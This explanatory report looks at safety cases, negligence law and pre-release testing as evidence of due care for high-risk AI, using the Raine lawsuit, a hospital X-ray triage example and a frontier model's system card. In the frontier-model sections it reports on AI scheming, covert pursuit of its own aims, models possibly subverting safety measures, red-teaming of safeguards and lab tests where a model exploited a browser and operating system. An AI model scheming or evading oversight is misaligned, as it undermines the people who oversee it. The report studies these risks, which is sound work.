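# Safety cases and pre-deployment testing as evidence of due care for high-risk AI systems

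## What due care means and which AI systems count as high-risk

Due care, or reasonable care, means the precautions that a reasonable person or company would take against foreseeable harm. An AI system is high-risk if its failure could cause serious harm or if a law lists it as high-risk. Companies that build or use such systems increasingly have to show that they took due care. Most of the evidence they offer was produced before any harm occurred, and it includes written safety arguments, test results, bias statistics, impact assessments, published reports and outside audits. Regulators and courts decide how much weight to give this evidence. American courts do so largely under the law of negligence, which judges developed in much older cases about barges, railways and doctors.

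In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI responded in a November court filing that GPT-4o, the model he used, "passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes the filing in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Adam's father, Raine (2025), citing press reports, told the US Senate that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety tests into one week to beat a Google product to market. According to *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, published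 by Daily Citizen, an advocacy group's outlet, the suit also alleges that testers asked GPT-4o only single harmful questions, on which it earned perfect scores in several categories, and never tested it in long conversations.

If every result in OpenAI's file is genuine, the file proves that the company ran certain tests and that the model passed them. It doesn't establish whether a reasonable company would have run other tests, or whether those tests would have changed the outcome for Adam Raine.

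### The parts of a negligence claim

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove every element of a negligence claim. Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, which accompany a law course, list five elements: duty (the law required someone in the defendant's position to take care), breach (the defendant took less care than that), factual cause (the breach contributed to the harm), scope of liability (the defendant should answer for this particular harm) and damages (the plaintiff suffered a harm that tort law compensates). Lawyers often combine factual cause and scope of liability under the name causation, which leaves four elements.

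A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when someone suffers physical injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. The duty is much narrower when the only harm is financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan argues that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, existing negligence doctrine gives that consumer no claim against anyone.

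Test results bear most directly on breach. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the main factors from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. They are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Test results also matter for causation. If a test that a company skipped would have found nothing, skipping it caused no harm, even if doing so was careless.

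Zipursky (2009) traces the role of foreseeability in duty, breach and proximate cause, an older name for scope of liability. In a decision that Sloven (2015) analyses, the Iowa Supreme Court limited scope of liability to harms among the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless. Several later arguments about AI depend on this test. Suppose a developer skips its tests for hacking ability and the model then recommends the wrong dose of a drug to a patient. Skipping the hacking tests may have been careless, but a dosing error is not among the risks that made it so. The plaintiff would need to point to a missing medical test instead.

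Judges have some freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and they expect courts in different states to disagree about when a developer should have foreseen that a criminal would misuse its model. Developers have made it harder to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned of it. Perhaps for that reason, Ramakrishnan found no case of a model's dangerous misbehaviour in which the developer pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Every defendant claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, so the defence depends mostly on the developer's testing records.

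### What a precaution is worth

The best-known attempt to say when a precaution is reasonable comes from a sunken barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and went down with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

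B < P × L.

He took the burden seriously, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and requiring an attendant only during daylight working hours.

A precaution rarely removes a risk altogether, so the useful version of the formula compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected harm it would prevent: B < ΔP × L, where ΔP is the fall in probability. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives an example. A $1,000 loss has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100. The victim can halve the chance for $40, which saves $50, and is careless not to. The other party could then remove the remaining risk for $60, but that would save only $50, so omitting it is not careless. If the victim had done nothing, the same $60 would have been worth spending. Whether due care requires a given test therefore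 depends on what other safeguards are already in place.

Suppose a developer can run a $2 million test before release that would cut the chance of a $5 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The test would prevent 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is careless. But the test reduces the risk only if the developer acts on what it finds. The 0.1 points could come, for example, from a 0.5 per cent chance that the model contains a flaw that would cause the loss, a 40 per cent chance that the test would catch such a flaw, and a 50 per cent chance that the developer would act on the warning, multiplied together. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, the test is worth nothing as a precaution. The burden of testing includes delay as well as the testers' wages, and a week's delay in a race with a competitor can cost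 far more than the test.

Very large losses complicate matters because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The chance of that damage is 2 per cent with no safety regime, 1 per cent with a basic regime costing $10 million, 0.5 per cent with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1 per cent with a comprehensive one costing $200 million. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

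| Step | Extra cost | Expected harm prevented | Company's own expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step passes Hand's test easily, but a company that must pay for any harm regardless of its care would stop at the basic regime, because further steps cost it more than they save it. Under negligence, it can escape liability altogether by being careful enough. By Ramakrishnan's numbers, this gives it a financial reason to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though he considers it a significant incentive to adopt both. If a court would accept the advanced regime as due care, the company would spend $50 million and avoid liability, which is less than the basic regime's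 $10 million plus $50 million in expected liability. If the court would insist on the comprehensive regime, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so a company that considered only the money would choose the basic regime and risk being held liable.

Jurors do not do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The arithmetic also requires estimates that probably no one can make. In the invented example, the test is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points, and the chance of an unprecedented AI accident is hard to estimate that precisely. It is much easier to prove what other companies do.

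### Industry custom

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each lost a barge. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after the morning report or its equivalent. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their personal radio sets were out of order. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radio sets.

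The tugs' owner could thus say it had done what nearly everyone in the business did. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A working radio set was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of dangers beyond the horizon. The ruling is a little narrower than its fame suggests, since Hand found no settled custom on radio sets, which only some tugs had. Fifteen years later, in the *Anna C* case, he was willing to let custom govern whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

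Later courts have gone further. A 1998 Vermont decision cites Hand alongside *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. Their position closely resembles that of a developer that ran every test its competitors ran but omitted an inexpensive one that would have caught the problem.

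Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, while following the applicable rules is typically necessary but not sufficient for due care. Relying on industry custom calls for further caution with frontier developers, the handful of firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, because the same article warns that one firm's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentive to be careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which applies the tugboat case to voluntary AI standards, adds that many labs disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to verify what the industry's practice is.

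### Care, safety and defect

Due care concerns what the company did, whereas safety concerns how the system turned out. A company can test diligently and still release a model that hurts someone, and a careless company can release a harmless one by luck. A clean test file is evidence about both care and safety, but a court in a negligence case would use it mainly to assess the company's conduct.

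Under products liability, a branch of tort law for things that companies sell or distribute, the plaintiff claims that the product was defective, and for some defects the maker can be liable even if it took care. The clearest example is a unit that left the factory with a flaw. Some courts also find a design defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Other courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Ramakrishnan notes that this approach comes close to negligence, so the testing record matters again.

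Whether an AI model is a product remains open. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was one. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced an American Law Institute project to work out principles for AI cases, and the institute was still holding meetings on a draft in June 2026. Even if AI models were firmly established as products, there would be gaps, because products liability covers only sale or distribution. If a thief steals a dangerous model from a badly guarded server and uses it to hurt people, the victims have to rely on negligence.

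Some scholars would hold developers of the most capable models liable for harm however careful they were, as the law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to these "abnormally dangerous" activities. His best argument is that negligence law doesn't cover harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That reply seems right as a matter of doctrine. It also means that thorough tests can help show a release was negligent, if the results were bad and the company went ahead.

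### What testing can do in law

Most often, a test is ordinary evidence that a judge or jury weighs along with everything else, as with OpenAI's scorecard in the Raine case. A record of diligent testing can also hurt the company that made it, because it shows what the company knew. Ramakrishnan points out that such a record can help a plaintiff prove causation and can expose the company to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. This risk might lead a narrowly self-interested company to avoid testing.

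Legislatures can counter that temptation by rewarding testing with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the company took reasonable care until the other side disproves it, or with a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet stated conditions. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies demonstrate reasonable care through a recognised risk management programme, but the state replaced the law in May 2026 before it took effect, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

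A law can also require testing, and a company that skips a mandatory test breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt. If somebody does get hurt, and the rule was meant to protect people like the victim, van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Laws and writers apply "high-risk" to AI systems that have little in common technically. Some make or influence consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a flat or medical treatment. Others are safety components of products, such as the software that decides when a car brakes. The EU's AI Act calls both kinds high-risk and puts the most capable general-purpose models under a separate heading, "systemic risk". This report also counts those frontier models as high-risk, because they could contribute to a catastrophe.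 California's statute on frontier models, for example, defines catastrophic risk to include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Hand's test applies very differently to these two kinds of system. A hiring tool that screens a million applicants will almost certainly treat some of them wrongly, and a statistician can measure how often. A frontier model's worst failure may never have happened, so there is no failure rate to measure, and its maker has to argue from what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. Ramakrishnan observes that the maker of a general-purpose model also has to foresee misuse across nearly every domain, while the maker of a narrow model has only one to consider.

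The categories overlap, since an employer can use a frontier model to sort job applications. They also don't cover every case. GPT-4o made no decision about Adam Raine of the kind that Colorado regulated, and it was not a safety component of anything. Negligence law still applies to GPT-4o because it is not limited to listed categories of AI systems.

Responsibility also depends on who did what. A developer builds an AI system or substantially modifies it; a deployer uses it on or for other people. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may well be liable, and the developer probably should not be unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Adapting the model made the university a developer as well as a deployer, so it needed to run its own tests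 on the diseases its patients had. An auditor checks the work of either one from outside. How much an audit adds to the company's own documentation depends on how much the auditor could see and whether the auditor has a financial stake in the result.

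## What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It explains why test results should mean that a model is safe to release, whereas a scorecard like the one OpenAI cited in the Raine case only lists the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing the method to AI from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It insists that the argument be about an outcome, so a developer has to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and can't just describe its process by saying that it used the best available tests. Reviewers should presume that the risk is unacceptable until the argument convinces them otherwise.

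A safety case records which dangers a company considered, what it did about them and why it thought that was enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases after the fact to decide whether a developer had been negligent in releasing a model. Even a convincing safety case does not settle whether a company took due care, because negligence depends on its conduct.

### The system, the claim and the threshold

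Suppose a hospital takes about 100 chest X-rays of adults a day. On average, two show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. Radiologists read the images in order of arrival, and the average wait is three hours. The hospital wants to use AI software that puts each new image in an urgent or a routine queue. A radiologist will still read every image, so the software changes only the order.

The safety case starts by describing the system and its setting: version 3.2 of the software, adult patients, the hospital's two scanners, the number of radiologists on duty and who may overrule the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI that acts through robots and other machines, recommends similar detail in the top claim, including the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The hospital's top claim is that version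 3.2 is safe enough for ordering adult chest X-rays from these two scanners, provided a radiologist reads every image.

A safety case then needs a threshold for "safe enough". In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a frontier model's probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes more modest requirements for a satellite system that spots wildfires. The system must find 95 per cent of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

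That last requirement is a comparison, and comparisons are common with AI because often nobody knows the right answer to measure against. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that these comparisons have a weakness, because in many cases nobody ever formally certified the human or automated system used as the baseline.

British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", rather than on a number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that whoever is responsible for the risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This standard is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, under which a company may skip any precaution that costs more than it saves.

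The hospital sets three conditions. The software must put at least 95 per cent of time-critical X-rays in the urgent queue, radiologists must open urgent images within 30 minutes, and no image may wait more than four hours. With about 730 time-critical X-rays a year, the first condition allows about 37 misses. The average wait today is three hours. Each missed patient could wait an hour longer than that, while nearly 700 others would wait at most 30 minutes. Someone has to decide whether that trade is acceptable, preferably before the first miss.

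### Hazards, sub-claims and evidence

Feakins and colleagues use definitions from an international standard, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The hospital lists four hazards. The software could send an image of a collapsed lung to the routine queue, raise so many false alarms that the urgent queue becomes slow, or crash and lose images. Radiologists could also relax when they know that the software has marked an image as routine.

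Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and only then consider accepting what is left. The hospital can largely eliminate the last hazard by showing radiologists a single list without labels.

A hazard list based only on written procedures will have gaps. Habli and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where nurses should have a written prescription before starting an infusion but sometimes act on a doctor's spoken instruction in an emergency. Software that required the prescription would block them. At the X-ray hospital, emergency doctors may routinely phone a radiologist for an immediate reading, and the software must not interfere with those calls.

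The hospital turns each hazard into a sub-claim and attaches evidence to it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software puts at least 95 per cent of time-critical X-rays in the urgent queue | It caught 392 of 400 in a test (98 per cent) | The test images resemble the hospital's own |
| Radiologists open urgent images within 30 minutes and all images within four hours | Logged times from a two-week trial | Staffing stays at the trial's level |
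| If the software fails, images go back to order of arrival | Engineers shut it down 20 times and lost no images | Other failures behave like a shutdown |
| Radiologists read routine images as carefully as before | Second readers found no extra errors in 500 images from the trial | Their care does not fade over the following months |

The reasoning that links the table to the top claim is that if the hospital has controlled every hazard, the system is safe enough. This holds only if the list of hazards is complete, so its completeness is another claim that needs support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call such a condition a sideclaim.

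They also split the use of evidence into two steps. "The software caught 392 of 400 time-critical images" is a measured claim, which the test file proves. "The software will catch at least 95 per cent at this hospital" is the useful claim, which has to be inferred from the first. The test's margin of error runs from about 96 to 99 per cent, but it accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for the possibility that they were the wrong kind of images.

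### A defeater and its answer

A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

A reviewer at the hospital notices that all 400 test images came from another hospital, which has a different make of scanner. This defeater removes the support for the useful claim, though the measured claim is still true. The hospital then tests the software on 300 time-critical X-rays from its own archive. The software catches 270, or 90 per cent, which is below the threshold and confirms the reviewer's concern.

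The developer responds by lowering the score at which the software treats an image as urgent. On 300 archive images that were not used for the adjustment, the software catches 294. But the lower cut-off also sends more harmless images to the urgent queue, which grows from 12 a day to 20. The waiting times from the trial are now out of date, so the hospital has to run the trial again before it can rely on the 30-minute claim. Even if the radiologists still keep to the limit, a question about a scanner will have reopened two of the four sub-claims.

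Gohar and colleagues want teams to record such episodes on a standard card. They drew on 46 papers to choose 16 items for the card, including who found the defeater and how, which version of the system it concerned, how severe it was, how the team responded, what risk remained and what should prompt another review. They also want teams to record rejected challenges, since an auditor can learn as much from those. They have tried the cards on only two systems. Like any test record, a card could count against the hospital in court if nobody had acted on it.

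At 98 per cent, the software will still miss about 15 time-critical X-rays a year, and a named person at the hospital has to accept that risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use a rough scale for doubts about the argument itself. Significant doubts have to be resolved, but minor ones can stay if there are few enough of them. For example, ten unresolved minor warnings might be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

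The safety case ends with a list of events that force a revision. For the hospital these include a new scanner, a new software version, a decision to X-ray children and a rise in missed cases. Buhl and colleagues suggest an expiry rule for frontier models, whose abilities can grow after release as people find better ways to prompt them and connect them to tools. Their sample case allows for one year of such improvements and for a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

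Lee and colleagues warn that when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so that the company's evidence describes a system that no longer exists. The company would also like to see a safety case for the model itself, but frontier developers do not currently give their customers one, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

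### Two notations

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software catches at least 95 per cent of time-critical X-rays". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument is the explanation of why that fact supports the claim.

Goal structuring notation (GSN) lays out a safety case as a diagram with several kinds of box. A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking a goal into smaller ones, such as "argue over each hazard in turn". A circle refers to a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Boxes at the side hold assumptions, justifications and context, such as the list of hazards. Habli and colleagues add small black squares at points where a reviewer might have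 doubts. Each square links to a separate argument about confidence, such as why the list of hazards is likely to be complete.

The main benefit of either notation is that it makes missing steps visible. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published CAE case for linking evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument in between. A diagram can't make weak evidence stronger, though. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), Britain's AISI, now the AI Security Institute, was unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases and expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the format.

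### Arguments for frontier models

A frontier model has no single use, so its developer cannot list hazards the way the hospital did. Buhl and colleagues describe three main lines of argument.

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and the developer tests for them and finds that the model lacks them. For this argument to hold, the experts must have identified the dangerous abilities correctly, the tests must reveal the model's full abilities, and users must not be able to add the missing ability later. The argument also depends on facts outside the model. Habli and colleagues observe that a model which could help an amateur make a biological weapon leads to harm only if the amateur has the motive and the materials.

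Inability arguments stop working as models improve. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests were enough for risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time were too weak to pose those risks. It added that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that safeguards prevent misuse. For example, the model refuses harmful requests, and monitoring catches users who get around the refusals. The usual evidence is that a red team, a group of people hired to break the safeguards, failed to do so. AISI notes that this result is weak evidence unless the developer also argues that the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard. The developer also has to assume that nobody will steal the model and remove the safeguards.

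The last of the three arguments is that the model could cause serious harm but can be trusted not to. This is the hardest to support, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, and AISI says researchers disagree about whether capable models will try to subvert safety measures. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as remaining risk. That would be a lot to accept, because a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 5,000 incidents in every million tasks if it carried over from tests to ordinary use, which it may not.

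Developers can also argue that containment and oversight would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it.

### How confidence combines

Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the hospital's four sub-claims. This figure is their degree of belief that a sub-claim is true, and it has nothing to do with the 95 per cent of X-rays that the software must catch. If the top claim needs all four sub-claims, and they are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply:

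0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

With ten such sub-claims, overall confidence is about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to be about 99.5 per cent confident in each sub-claim.

In practice, sub-claims are seldom independent. A shortage of radiologists, for example, would lengthen waiting times and make careless reading more likely. If each sub-claim is 95 per cent likely to be true but they may not be independent, the probability that all are true can only be given as a range, which is 80 to 95 per cent for four sub-claims and 50 to 95 per cent for ten.

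Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence levels or adding up the doubts (which gives the bottom of that range). They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are very low and hardly reflect the content of the argument. They now choose a rule based on how the sub-claims relate to each other. The table applies their rules to three sub-claims held at 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

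| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts and subtract from 100 | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| They overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the same claim, independently | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100 | 99.7% |

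The same three estimates can thus produce very different answers, so it is important to describe the argument correctly. Sometimes multiplying them is right. Bloomfield and Rushby rework an example about taking a dangerous AI function offline within a week. Someone has to detect the problem (48 per cent confidence), then revise the safety case (81 per cent), then remove the function (56 per cent). Each estimate after the first assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the overall confidence is their product, about 22 per cent.

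The bottom row of the table is the tempting one for a company because it rewards accumulating evidence. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence that could fail for a common reason. For example, if the same two radiologists labelled the images in both of the hospital's archive tests, a consistent error in their labelling would undermine both tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by multiplying the result by their confidence that the evidence is independent. In their own example, however, confidence in a claim falls when supporting evidence is added, which should not happen. Testing alone gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim about some software, but adding a second method, with 90 per cent confidence that the two are independent, reduces the total to 89.5 per cent.

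In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods and found counterexamples to nine, in which the methods gave odd results of this kind. The papers on the other three had no worked example that they could suitably vary. In one test, they replaced the good evidence about one of 21 hazards with very bad evidence, and the computed support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. When they then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, support fell to 0.08. With another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 89 to 86 per cent.

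Their other objections apply whichever formula is used. Nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the inputs are guesses. Few of the papers specify how high a score must be before a company may deploy the system. People can also trust a precise-looking score more than the guesses behind it justify.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check the logic and deal with the defeaters before calculating anything. At that stage they would reject an argument with one terrible piece of evidence or a hazard list nobody believed. They call the example with the relabelled hazards contrived, because real arguments divide along natural lines. They add that words can be misunderstood too, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. But they concede that managers before the Challenger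 disaster relied on risk figures that hid the engineers' fears.

The reply resolves most of the counterexamples, but it leaves the hard part to human judgement before the calculation starts. It also relies on worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments, such as testing whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results.

The time required is another common complaint. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) looked at six published cases, which averaged 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 defeaters. They estimate that scoring a case of about that size takes 13 hours with their own method and 14 or 26 hours with two others. Those totals assume five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. That may be enough time to check that someone signed a document,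 but it is hardly enough to judge a test of a frontier model.

The numbers are most useful for showing how much hangs on the chance that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the confidence that the argument is right. Suppose a developer argues that its model meets the sample threshold of one in ten million a year. Reviewers are 81 per cent confident in the argument and think that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.19 × 0.001, or roughly one in 5,000, which is some 1,900 times the threshold. To get near the threshold, the reviewers would have to be at least 99.99 per cent confident in the argument, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that for a new kind of model.

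### Where the academic proposals disagree

The proposals share the same basic parts. They differ mainly over when the work should start and how much it should cover.

Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues object that researchers who followed this approach borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They analyse hazards systematically, record what they did about each one and state what risk remains. In much of the frontier AI work, by contrast, researchers argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only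 one step among many.

The X-ray example supports the criticism. The hospital discovered the scanner problem in a late test, but the developer could have prevented it by training the software on images from several makes of scanner. The criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, because their sample case includes a report on how the developer identified risks, and they mention that some industries start the safety case before they build anything.

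Frontier developers also find it harder than aircraft makers to list hazards in advance. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. A list of hazards written at the design stage is therefore bound to be incomplete. Developers have good reason to keep revising the list, but its gaps don't justify skipping it.

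The choice of hazards matters just as much. Feakins and colleagues note that some work on frontier AI considers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which leaves out the psychological harm a flattering chatbot can cause. A safety case for GPT-4o limited to harms of that scale could have been flawless without covering anything that happened to Adam Raine.

Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, propose the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which places the safety case for the model within a case for the whole system, and places both within an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. At the hospital, the ethical argument would cover whether the 15 or so patients whose X-rays the software misses each year come disproportionately from one group, which a good average can hide. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical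 methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements that anyone can check.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, focus more on reuse. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into templates, which they try out on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Templates would make cases easier to write and compare, but they could also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking. Feakins and colleagues also favour reusable patterns, but they oppose turning safety arguments into fixed rules because the method is meant to fit the argument to the system.

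There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because the idea seemed sound, without conclusive proof that they worked.

Barrett and colleagues raise a newer problem, which is that a safety case may now exist without anyone having understood it. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood their system, but companies now work under great time pressure and AI can produce a coherent-looking case. They propose that whoever approves a system should also state in writing what they do and do not understand, and be ready to explain the argument, predict what would change it and challenge it. They have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. A court could ask the hospital's medical director much the same questions, starting with why it mattered which scanner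 the test images came from.

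## Tests of abilities, safeguards and behaviour before release

A frontier developer's safety case rests mostly on tests that the company and its contractors run before release. The four main designs are tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and tests of whether the model breaks rules when that would help it finish a task. Each design supports a different claim, so a company can run many tests and still have no evidence for the claim its safety case needs.

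OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains detailed results from most of these designs. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

To test for a dangerous ability, experts set tasks that require it and decide what score would worry them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

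OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short description and the patch, and earned points for each step towards running its own code on the target. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. The security firm Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target.

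OpenAI's own experts then had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without hints. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. They later realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked the model to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model took over the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

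Although two targets are a tiny sample, one success is enough to prove that a model can do something, whereas no number of failures proves that it can't. However, OpenAI's threshold refers to many systems, and Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened ones. Given this doubt, OpenAI took the cautious option and classed Astra as Critical.

### Trials with and without the model

Researchers run trials to measure how much a model would help a criminal who could also use a search engine or a textbook, because a high test score doesn't measure this. They recruit people with some basic training, choose at random who may use the model, and give everyone the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. They then compare the two groups' results and call the difference uplift. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two such trials, one on a virology protocol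 and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

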